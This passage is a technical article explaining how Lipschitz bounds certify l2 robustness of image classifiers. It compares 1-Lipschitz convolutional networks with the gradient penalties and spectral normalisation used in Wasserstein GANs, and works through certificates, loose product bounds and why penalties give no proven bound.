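# Certified l2 robustness of 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks compared with spectral normalisation and gradient penalties

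## How does a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Anyone who knows this constant for an image classifier can run the network once on an image and compute a distance within which no change to the image alters the predicted class. Some researchers therefore build 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and have a constant proven to be at most 1. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties are the best-known tools from separate work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. These tools tend to lower the constant during training but come with no proof of its final value.

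Interest in such a distance comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ from ordinary ones by too little to notice. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks in this way. Szegedy and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found it independently in deep image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), recounts that Szegedy's group already suspected that the Lipschitz constant was involved. They treated the network as a sequence of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a disturbance, and found that the bounds were very large.

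Most defences against adversarial examples have no proof behind them. Adversarial training, the best known, trains the network on perturbed images that an attack has found, and one can only judge the result by attacking it again. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that Athalye and colleagues found many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. Exact verification with a constraint solver gives proofs, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so it takes too much computation for a network of any interesting size. A Lipschitz bound gives a proof with much less computation.

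### Distances, layers and the product rule

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The l2 norm of such a list, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squares, and the l2 distance between two images is the norm of their difference. A classifier computes from the image x a vector F(x) with one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

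‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant describes the network's scores rather than its predicted class, which changes abruptly at a decision boundary and so cannot satisfy the Lipschitz inequality.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map, multiplication by a matrix W, is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Adding a fixed bias doesn't change the constant, because the bias cancels in the difference between two outputs. For a differentiable nonlinear function, the constant is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function near a given point. The largest norm bounds the whole function because, at each step along the straight line from x to y, the function stretches distance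 by at most that amount. With a single output, the Jacobian is just the gradient, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state the result in that form in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

Networks consist of many layers, and constants multiply along the chain. If g follows f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − y‖.

By the product rule, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A plain network alternates linear maps, such as convolutions, with nonlinear functions called activations. A linear map's constant is its spectral norm. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1, so the constant of a plain ReLU network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its linear maps. For example, three linear maps with norms 2, 3 and 0.5 give a bound of 3. If every linear map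 has a norm of at most 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

Some common components can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Luo and colleagues calculate a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a popular activation. A residual block, which adds its input x to the output of an inner function φ, has a constant of up to 1 + Lip(φ). If each inner function has constant 1, the bound for twenty such blocks in sequence is 2 to the power 20, or about a million.

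### The certificate

Suppose the network correctly classifies an image x as class t. The margin is the score of class t minus the highest other score. How far must an attacker move the image before another class's score equals that of class t?

Take any rival class i and consider the difference of the two scores, F_t − F_i. One obtains this difference from the score vector by a dot product with the vector that has 1 in position t, −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the dot product is a linear map with constant √2. By the product rule, the difference of the two scores has a constant of at most √2 L. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the difference can therefore fall by at most √2 L ‖δ‖. It started no lower than the margin, and so it stays positive as long as √2 L ‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin. The argument applies to every rival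 class at once, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

No perturbation shorter than this radius can change the prediction, and nobody has to search through perturbations to establish it.

The factor √2 may look surprising, since each score on its own can move by L ‖δ‖ and two scores moving in opposite directions would seem to require a factor of 2. But the whole score vector moves by at most L ‖δ‖, and the two scores have to share that budget. The worst division is an equal one: the correct score falls by L ‖δ‖ / √2, the rival rises by as much, and the gap closes by √2 L ‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the result by way of this maximisation. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, arrive at the same condition by supposing that a perturbation has flipped the prediction and working out how large the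 margin could have been. (The weights of the last layer sometimes permit a somewhat longer radius.)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5 / 1.414, or 0.354. Digital images usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255, so this radius is about 90 steps (90/255). The prediction would not change if an attacker altered a single colour value by just under 90 steps, or all 3,072 values of a small image by about 1.6 steps each.

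Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, because the order of the scores is the same. The margin grows to 5, but L grows to 10, so the radius is still 5 / 14.14 = 0.354. A large margin alone therefore doesn't guarantee a large radius. Requiring L = 1 also doesn't limit the predictions a network can make, since dividing any network's scores by a proven bound on its constant leaves every prediction unchanged. A larger radius requires a larger margin relative to L, which the losses used to train 1-Lipschitz networks encourage.

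The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. If the network misclassifies an image, the same formula, applied to the gap between its two highest scores, gives a radius within which the wrong prediction stays the same. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, which may be much further away.

### Three accuracies and the quantity between them

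Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every perturbation of length ε or less. Nobody can compute true robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on it.

Certified robust accuracy counts the correctly classified images with a certified radius of at least ε. Every one of these is truly robust, but there may be other robust images for which the proof falls short. Empirical robust accuracy counts the images that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks that somebody has tried. It includes all the truly robust images, and possibly others for which a better attack would have succeeded. Hence

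certified ≤ true ≤ empirical ≤ standard.

Certified accuracy can be well below accuracy under attack, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. Li and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Averaged over five runs, their larger network had a standard accuracy of 72.16% and a certified robust accuracy of 58.26% at a radius of 36/255. Its accuracy was 64.12% under projected gradient descent, an attack that increases the loss in small steps and returns to the permitted ball whenever it leaves. Li and colleagues don't restate the radius beside the attack results, but it was probably also 36/255. If so, the true robust accuracy was between about 58% and 64%, because about 6% of the images withstood the attack but were not certified.

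The upper end of this bracket depends on the attacker's skill. Li and colleagues also ran two attacks that use only the network's decisions, but they tested them on just the first 100 test images because the attacks required so much computation. The boundary attack reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 71.0%. The point-wise attack left it at 78.4%, so someone who had tried only that attack might have thought the network invulnerable. The certified figure does not depend on the attacker's skill, though a better proof could raise it.

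Papers on CIFAR-10 usually report certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and often also at 72/255 and 108/255. For each radius, the table gives the margin that a network with L = 1 needs and the size of the change when an attacker spreads it evenly over the image.

| Radius | As a decimal | Margin needed at L = 1 | Equal change to all 3,072 values, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
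| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.60 | 1.9 |

The image in the worked example has a margin of 0.5, so it would count as certified at the first two radii but not at the third. All three radii are small by the standards of human vision. Certified accuracy at 36/255 does not guarantee robustness to blur, rotation or a sticker on a road sign, any of which can change an image by a much larger l2 distance.

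### Why a finite constant is not enough

Every ordinary feed-forward ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so the formula gives a positive radius for each of its correct, untied predictions. The constant is finite because the network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the network computes one fixed linear map plus a constant, and there are only finitely many patterns of active units. L is the largest spectral norm among these linear maps, and *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that it is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. (Standard attention layers, which transformers use, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.) But L is unknown, so a certificate needs a proven upper bound on L that is small enough to leave a useful radius.

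Computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, and even approximating it well is intractable under a standard assumption of complexity theory, according to results collected in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). The product of spectral norms is easy to compute and is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. Consider two layers on a plane, with no activation between them. The first stretches the horizontal direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the vertical by the same factor, and the second does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 100 because it assumes that both layers stretch the same direction most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product is also loose because it holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, and so doesn't use the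 fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

The looseness of the product bound compounds across layers in deep networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet and compared it with the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of 200,000 images. The bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Even before training, it was about 10^27. With a bound of that size, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 10^-26, which is too small to register in any image format.

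Khromov and Singh make a fair case that the sampled value is much closer than the product bound to the true Lipschitz constant. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1, while a dense search over a million points gave 144.2. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms for a smaller network, ResNet18, and found that the norm rose by less than a factor of two at mixtures of these images. This is good evidence for their purpose, which was to learn how networks behave on and around real data.

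The largest gradient found by sampling cannot certify a prediction, because it is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L makes the radius too large. In the toy problem, the product bound gives a radius about 2.7 times smaller than the dense search suggests, which is conservative but safe. The sampled value gives a radius about 6% too large. Even this small error matters, because an adversary can search for a steep region that the sample missed, and no finite sample can rule one out by itself.

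A certified radius can be too small because the bound on L is loose or because the certificate itself is. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each contributed for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about 80 times longer. The gap between their upper bound on L and the largest gradient they could find accounted for a factor of about 40. Replacing the global constant with a local one, the steepest slope near the particular image, would have gained only a further factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local estimate and the attack. The figure of 40 may be somewhat too high, because they had to estimate the true constant by sampling gradients. But when they trained the same architecture with the upper bound in the loss, that factor fell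 to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. So the layer-by-layer bound is loose for networks trained without regard to it, but it need not be loose for others.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image. By the formula, that radius at L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller than the ResNet's. The formula also implies that the ResNet must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100 to lose a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07. If anything, the comparison understates the 1-Lipschitz network's advantage, because its prediction provably holds within 0.24, while the ResNet's is known to fail at 0.07. The example covers only one image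 and does not measure the difference over a test set.

Some certified accuracies in the literature come from randomised smoothing instead of a Lipschitz bound. This method, which works with any classifier, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them, and derives a radius from how large a majority receive the same label. Because the noise is sampled, the radius holds only with a chosen level of confidence and takes many runs of the network to compute, whereas the margin certificate is deterministic and takes one. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that smoothing reached much higher certified accuracies, and limited their own claims to deterministic certificates.

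## What do GANs need from a Lipschitz constraint, and why does a gradient penalty not give a bound?

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation became popular because they make GANs easier to train, and GAN training needs much less from a Lipschitz constraint than a certificate does. In a GAN, the generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator scores how likely an image is to be real. Training alternates between the two networks, and the generator is trained to raise the scores of its own images. It learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change a generated image to raise its score, and never compares its images with real ones directly.

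If the discriminator is too good, this gradient can vanish. In the original GAN, training against the best possible discriminator amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which all the real data sit at the point 0 and all the generated data sit at the point t. The two distributions overlap only when t is 0, and the divergence is the same for every other t, so moving the generated data from 1,000 to 0.001 doesn't reduce it.

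### The Wasserstein distance and its dual

The Wasserstein distance does reflect such progress. It measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, as the smallest possible sum of each amount of mass times the distance it travels. In Zhao's example the Wasserstein distance is |t|, which shrinks steadily as the generated data approach the real data.

Searching over all ways of moving the mass is impractical during training, but a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number as a maximum over functions:

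W = maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of (average of f on real data − average of f on generated data).

For any 1-Lipschitz function f, the gap between its average scores on the real and generated data is at most W. If a plan moves mass from x to y, then f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖. Averaged over the whole plan, the left side is that gap and the right side is the average distance the plan moves mass. The inequality holds for every plan, and W is the smallest such average distance. The harder half of the theorem is that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches W. In Zhao's example with t > 0, f(x) = −x reaches it, because it gives the real data a score of 0 and the generated data a score of −t.

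Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou built the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) on this formula. They replaced the discriminator with a critic, a network whose score can be any real number. Training the critic widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and training the generator narrows it. The critic needs some Lipschitz constraint, because otherwise multiplying its scores by 10 would widen the gap tenfold without the critic learning anything about the images.

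The exact constant matters little in GAN training. If the critic ranges over functions with Lipschitz constant at most K, the maximum is K times W, and the best critic is the best 1-Lipschitz critic multiplied by K. Its gradients point in the same directions and are K times as long, which a change in the learning rate can offset. A certificate requires the actual value of the constant, because the certified radius depends on it.

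A GAN critic also doesn't need the constraint everywhere. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, prove that the maximum is still W even if f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ is required only when x is a possible real point and y a possible generated one. The critic can take any values on other inputs. But an attacker who perturbs a photograph usually produces an image that is neither a possible real point nor a possible generated one, so a certificate needs the constraint to hold at inputs that this weaker condition leaves out.

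### Weight clipping

The original WGAN constrained its critic by weight clipping. After every update, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each weight to the interval [−c, c]. This gives a proven Lipschitz bound. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) note that an m × n matrix with entries in [−c, c] has a spectral norm of at most c√(mn). The product rule then combines these layer bounds into a bound for the whole network.

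The bound is very loose. For ten layers of 512 by 512 weights and c = 0.01, it is 5.12 per layer and about 12 million for the network. If each weight is c or −c, chosen at random, each layer has a spectral norm of only about 0.45, and the true constant of the network is at most about 0.0004. The network's actual slope can therefore be far too low even when the proven bound is far too high.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports several faults in clipped critics. When the researchers trained 12-layer networks on a toy dataset with the clipping threshold c set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient either grew or decayed exponentially as it passed back through the layers at every setting. They also trained critics to convergence on several toy distributions, with the generated data fixed at the real data plus Gaussian noise. The clipped critics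 learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure of the data, and clipping pushed their weights towards the two ends of the allowed interval. Gulrajani and colleagues don't claim that these faults always occur, but they saw similar ones when they limited the weights in other ways, including weight decay.

### The gradient penalty

Their alternative, WGAN-GP, leaves the weights free and acts on the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its input. A differentiable function on the whole input space is 1-Lipschitz exactly when this gradient has a norm of at most 1 everywhere. Writing D for the critic, they train it to minimise

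average of D on generated images − average of D on real images + λ × average of (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)².

The last term penalises the squared difference between 1 and the norm of D's gradient at a random point on the straight line between a real image x and a generated image x̃. This point is x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. Gulrajani and colleagues used a weight λ of 10 in all their experiments and, by default, updated the critic five times for each generator update.

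Gulrajani and colleagues give a theoretical and a practical reason for enforcing the constraint only on these lines. The theoretical reason is that if the optimal transport plan moves mass from a real point x to a generated point y, the best critic's score must fall by exactly ‖x − y‖ between them. A 1-Lipschitz function can't fall by more than one unit per unit of distance, so the score must fall at that rate all along the line, and its gradient has norm 1 there. The practical reason is that enforcing the constraint everywhere is intractable, whereas enforcing it along these lines "seems sufficient" and worked well in their experiments.

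The theoretical argument for WGAN-GP does not quite fit the algorithm. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019) point out in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective* that the best critic has gradient norm 1 between points paired by the optimal transport plan, while WGAN-GP pairs real and generated images at random. The best critic need not have gradient norm 1 between random pairs, or be differentiable everywhere.

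The penalty above is two-sided because it also penalises gradients shorter than 1. A one-sided version replaces the last term with λ × average of max(0, ‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)², which is zero wherever the norm is at most 1. This is closer to the definition of a 1-Lipschitz function, which may be flat in places. According to Kwon and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues argued for the one-sided form in 2018 because forcing the norm up to 1 can harm training. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two forms on randomly chosen architectures and found that the two-sided penalty did better slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

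### Why a small penalty does not bound the constant

Neither form of the penalty gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, for three separate reasons.

The penalty is an average, whereas the Lipschitz constant is a supremum, the least number that no slope exceeds. Suppose the one-sided penalty, before multiplication by λ, averages 0.01. The gradient norm could then be 1.1 at every sampled point. It could also be 2 at 1% of the points, or 11 at one point in 10,000, with norms of at most 1 at the rest in either case.

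Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues observe that if the true average of the two-sided penalty is zero, the critic's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere under the sampling distribution. This does not constrain the gradient at inputs off the lines between real and generated images. The lines also move as the generator changes during training, and the penalty stops constraining the critic in regions that are no longer sampled. Zhao likewise contrasts the penalty, which is a local condition, with the duality theorem, which requires a global one.

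The third reason would remain even if one could penalise every point in the input space. The penalty is only one term of the loss, and the optimiser will accept some violation if the other terms fall by more. Take real data at one point and generated data at another, a distance t away, with a critic that has slope s between them. The critic's loss is −st + λ(s − 1)², which is smallest at

s = 1 + t/(2λ).

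With λ = 10 and t = 10, the best slope is 1.5, so even a perfectly optimised critic exceeds the limit of 1 by 50%. The slope returns to 1 only if the generator closes the distance or λ grows without limit. The one-sided penalty has the same minimum, because the two forms are equal whenever the slope is above 1. Training a classifier with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, similarly favours steeper slopes, because larger score differences keep reducing the loss on images the classifier already gets right.

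### A cone that the penalty misses

In high dimensions, the gap between a function's average slope and the supremum of its slope can be very large. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions, the set of all possible 32 by 32 colour images, and a function is zero except on a ball of radius 0.1 inside the cube, where it rises as a cone to height 1 at the centre. Its slope on the cone is 1/0.1 = 10, so its Lipschitz constant is 10.

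The one-sided penalty is nonzero only on the ball, where each point contributes (10 − 1)² = 81. With a weight of 10, the total is 810 times the volume of the ball. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume below 1, and shrinking the radius to 0.1 multiplies the volume by 0.1 to the power 3,072. So the penalty is less than 810 × 10^-3072, which is less than 10^-3069. (It is in fact far smaller, about 10^-6535, because in high dimensions even the ball of radius 1 has almost no volume.)

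A training run would almost certainly miss the cone. Gulrajani and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 100,000 generator updates, with five critic updates per generator update and batches of 64, which comes to about 32 million sampled points. If those points were uniform on the cube, the probability that any of them fell in the ball would be below 10^-3064.

The two-sided penalty is no better at detecting the cone. It would add about 10 to the loss for this function, but only because the function is flat elsewhere, and it would add as much without the cone. For a linear function of slope 1 with the cone added, the two-sided penalty is also practically zero, although the slope reaches 11 in places.

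The cone would make a certificate false. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 0.5 on an image at the edge of such a cone in the runner-up class's score, and the other scores are constant nearby. Assuming a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give a certified radius of 0.354, but moving the image by only 0.05 towards the centre of the cone would raise the runner-up's score by 0.5 and reduce the margin to zero.

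Ordinary networks can represent such functions. A ReLU network with 6,144 units in one layer and one in the next can compute max(0, 1 − a Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|), because each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. With a = 0.18, this is a flat-faced spike with a height of 1 and a slope of 10 that also occupies a negligible part of the cube.

The example proves that a function can have a tiny penalty and a large Lipschitz constant, but not that training produces such functions. The loss does not reward a spike in an empty part of the input space, and in practice the samples lie on lines between images instead of filling the cube evenly. But a proof based on the penalty has to exclude every such function, and no value of the penalty does.

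### What trained critics look like

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether WGAN-GP finds a critic close to the best one. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, in place of real and generated data, and trained a critic on them for 300,000 updates. Because the sets were finite, they could compute the exact Wasserstein distance by linear programming, which gave 41.21. The critic's estimate was about a tenth of that, and it stayed far too low when they varied the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and architecture.

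A critic with Lipschitz constant K can reach a gap of K times the distance, and K is unknown, so they first divided the gap by the largest gradient norm at the sampled points. This norm is a lower bound on K, so any error from this correction makes the estimate too large, which strengthens their result. The test was also easier than real training, where the generated distribution changes after every few critic updates. Even in two dimensions, with a generator learning a mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the corrected estimate.

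The title of the paper makes a stronger claim, that WGANs succeed because of this failure. Stanczuk and colleagues support it with an experiment on photographs of faces. They compared WGAN-GP with the c-transform, which computes the distance between two small batches of images very accurately. The c-transform produced blurry faces and WGAN-GP realistic ones. They explain this by the fact that a batch of cluster centres, which look like averages of many images, is closer to a typical real batch than a second real batch is, so the distance between batches favours blurry images. But the distance between small batches is a poor estimate of the distance between whole distributions. They estimate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples, even for a Gaussian in 20 dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that accurate batch distances make a bad training signal, but it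 can't show directly what an accurate distance between the distributions would do. For that, Stanczuk and colleagues rely on a separate argument, that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look.

Kwon and colleagues proposed a training method without a gradient penalty. It compares several versions of the dual formula on each batch and corrects the critic when they are inconsistent. On two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, their critic had gradient norm 1 almost everywhere, while WGAN-GP, with penalty weights of 1 and 10, was less accurate after the same training time. On image data, they computed the steepest slope, |D(x) − D(y)| / ‖x − y‖, between any two images in a sample of 64 real and 64 generated ones, and it stayed close to 1 for their critic.

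The WGAN-GP critics had slopes that were too low. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the two-sided penalty, which pushes the gradient norm to 1 even at points where the best critic would have a different norm. So their conclusion that standard methods fail to enforce the constraint doesn't mean that they observed slopes above 1 on images. The low slopes also don't show that the true constant is below 1, because the slope between two images is an average over the line between them, and a long line can include a very steep stretch and still have a low average slope. For the same reason, the measured slopes near 1 for their own method don't certify a bound.

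Both studies give good evidence that WGAN-GP does not produce the critic that the duality theorem describes, but neither measures the true Lipschitz constant of a trained critic.

### What GAN training gains without a bound

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas use a two-dimensional example to explain why the penalty helps even when the critic is neither 1-Lipschitz nor close to the best one. The real data lie on the line x₁ = 1 and the generated data on the line x₁ = −1. The discriminator is a sigmoid, a smooth step between 0 and 1. If its steepest slope is 1, its gradient at the generated data is about 0.07. If the steepest slope is 2, nearly all of the change happens midway between the two lines, and the gradient at the generated data falls to about 0.003, some 26 times less. Limiting the slope spreads the change out, so the generator still gets a usable signal. For this purpose it is enough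 to limit the slope between the real and generated data, which is where WGAN-GP samples.

Gulrajani and colleagues showed how much stability this can bring by training 200 randomly drawn architectures on small ImageNet pictures, each once as an ordinary GAN and once with WGAN-GP. They counted a run as successful if its images reached a given Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, only WGAN-GP succeeded on another 147, and the ordinary GAN never succeeded alone. They say they designed the set of architectures to show a regime in which their method does well.

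The success of WGAN-GP may not be due to the Wasserstein loss. Stanczuk and colleagues cite work by Kodali and colleagues and by Fedus and colleagues, which suggests that limiting the discriminator's slope helps regardless of which distance the loss is meant to measure. They also cite a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, in which ordinary GANs with well-chosen settings performed about as well as WGAN-GP. On this reading, the penalty helps GANs as a regulariser and doesn't need to enforce a bound to do so.

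Later GAN practice fits that reading, because many of the penalties now in use don't aim for a slope of 1. The R1 penalty is the average squared gradient norm at real images, and R2 is the same at generated images. Both pull the gradient towards 0. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains that the generator should stop changing once its images match the real ones, and that the simplest way to ensure this is for the discriminator to be flat at real images. R3GAN combines R1 and R2 with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs, and *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to images of embryos. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) also uses both penalties, but estimates the gradients from small differences in the discriminator's output, because differentiating a gradient a second time takes a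 lot of computation.

The WGAN-GP penalty is also still used. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues use it in their 2025 GAN and describe it as a practical approximation to the constraint in their theory. *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (2026), which corrects physics measurements for detector distortion, uses it too, after spectral normalisation proved too restrictive.

Requiring smoothness can hurt a discriminator when the task has sharp boundaries. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains simulated road users to imitate recorded traffic, using a discriminator that scores how realistic their behaviour is. WGAN-GP, R1 and R2 all modestly improved an existing method, mainly by making these scores less variable. But a small change in a car's position can determine whether it has collided or left the road, and a discriminator constrained to be smooth represents such abrupt changes poorly.

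### Penalties in classifiers

Researchers have used similar penalties to make classifiers more robust, some acting on derivatives at the training images and others on the weights. Yoshida and Miyato proposed spectral norm regularisation. Cissé and colleagues proposed the Parseval penalty for their Parseval networks, whose weight matrices are close to orthogonal.

| Penalty | Term added to the loss | What it controls | What it leaves free |
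|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Squared norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image | How fast the loss changes at training images | Individual scores; all other inputs |
| Jacobian | Sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian | How far the network stretches small changes to training images | All other inputs |
| Spectral norm regularisation | Sum of the layers' squared spectral norms | The largest singular value of each weight matrix | The final size of each norm; the smaller singular values |
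| Parseval | Sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I for each weight matrix W | All singular values, which it pulls towards 1 | The final distance of each singular value from 1 |

A penalty on the input gradient of the loss can be small where the scores change steeply, if the network is confident in the correct class. With cross-entropy, this gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the scores times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, that difference has a length of at most 0.0014. A Jacobian with a spectral norm of 100 then produces a loss gradient no longer than 0.14.

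The Jacobian penalty doesn't have this weakness, because the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries is at least the square of its spectral norm. It limits the stretch at the training images. But it is still an average over sampled points, traded off against the rest of the loss, so it has the same three gaps as WGAN-GP, and the cone example applies to it unchanged.

Such penalties can nevertheless move the decision boundary away from the data. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas derive them from the approximation

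distance to the boundary ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where f is the score of a two-class classifier and changes sign at the boundary. Reducing the gradient while keeping the score large should increase the distance. They tested this on two interleaved spirals, one a scaled copy of the other. Without a penalty, the average distance from a data point to the boundary was about 0.25, and with various gradient penalties it was between 0.31 and 0.85. The approximation is exact only if f is linear, though. If the function gets steeper a short way from x, the true distance is smaller than the formula suggests, so it can't serve as a certified radius.

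Penalties on weights avoid the problem of sampling, because a layer's spectral norm limits how much its linear map can stretch any input. But the penalty still trades off against the rest of the loss, so spectral norm regularisation discourages large norms without setting a limit on them. Even ten layers with a moderate norm of 1.5 each give a product bound of 58. However, one can compute the true norms after training and multiply them to get a valid bound.

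The Parseval penalty allows a similar check using only its final value. For one matrix W, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. If r is the square root of this penalty, every singular value σ of W satisfies |σ² − 1| ≤ r, so the spectral norm is at most √(1 + r). If r is 0.1 for every layer, the bound is about 1.05 per layer, 1.6 for ten layers and 11 for fifty. For a matrix with more columns than rows, the same argument works with WWᵀ. Because the penalty also raises small singular values towards 1, it counteracts the shrinking of gradients that Gulrajani and colleagues saw under weight clipping.

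This calculation assumes that W is the whole linear map from the layer's input to its output, which is true for a fully connected layer. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so the matrix of its linear map, the convolution operator, is much larger than the reshaped kernel, in which each weight appears once. If the penalty acts on the reshaped kernel, r bounds only that matrix's spectral norm, and the norm of the convolution operator can be larger.

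## Why does spectral normalisation not make a convolutional network 1-Lipschitz?

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm every time the network runs, instead of penalising large norms. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka et al., 2018) introduced it for GAN discriminators, arguing that it makes them 1-Lipschitz. According to the paper, every weight matrix has norm 1 after the division, and ReLU and similar activations have Lipschitz constant 1. The discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is at most 1.

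The argument is correct for a plain network of fully connected layers if one divides by the exact norms. But Miyato and colleagues used convolutional discriminators and divided by estimates of the norms. Either difference can push the true Lipschitz constant above 1.

### The algorithm

One layer of their plain discriminator is a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input channels and 128 output channels. Each output channel has a filter of 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 weights. Miyato and colleagues lay these filters out as the rows of a matrix W, the reshaped kernel, which has 128 rows and 576 columns. They also keep a vector u of 128 numbers, which starts out random. At each training update, the algorithm treats every layer as follows:

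1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
2. Multiply v by W, scale the result to length 1, and store it as the new u.
3. Compute uᵀWv, which is the estimate of W's spectral norm.
4. Run the network with W divided by this estimate, and update W by gradient descent.

The first two steps are one round of power iteration. Each round enlarges the part of v along the direction that W stretches most, relative to the other parts, so v turns towards that direction. This can take many rounds from a random start, but W changes only slightly in one update, so the stored u is usually close to correct already. Miyato and colleagues found that one round per update was enough for their purpose. A full singular value decomposition at every update would have been slow.

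The gradient in step 4 passes through the division. Miyato and colleagues show that this adds a term to the gradient that counteracts growth along the direction that the layer stretches most, which keeps the layer from becoming too sensitive to a single pattern. Li and colleagues later tried a related method and found that dividing during the forward pass worked better than dividing after each update.

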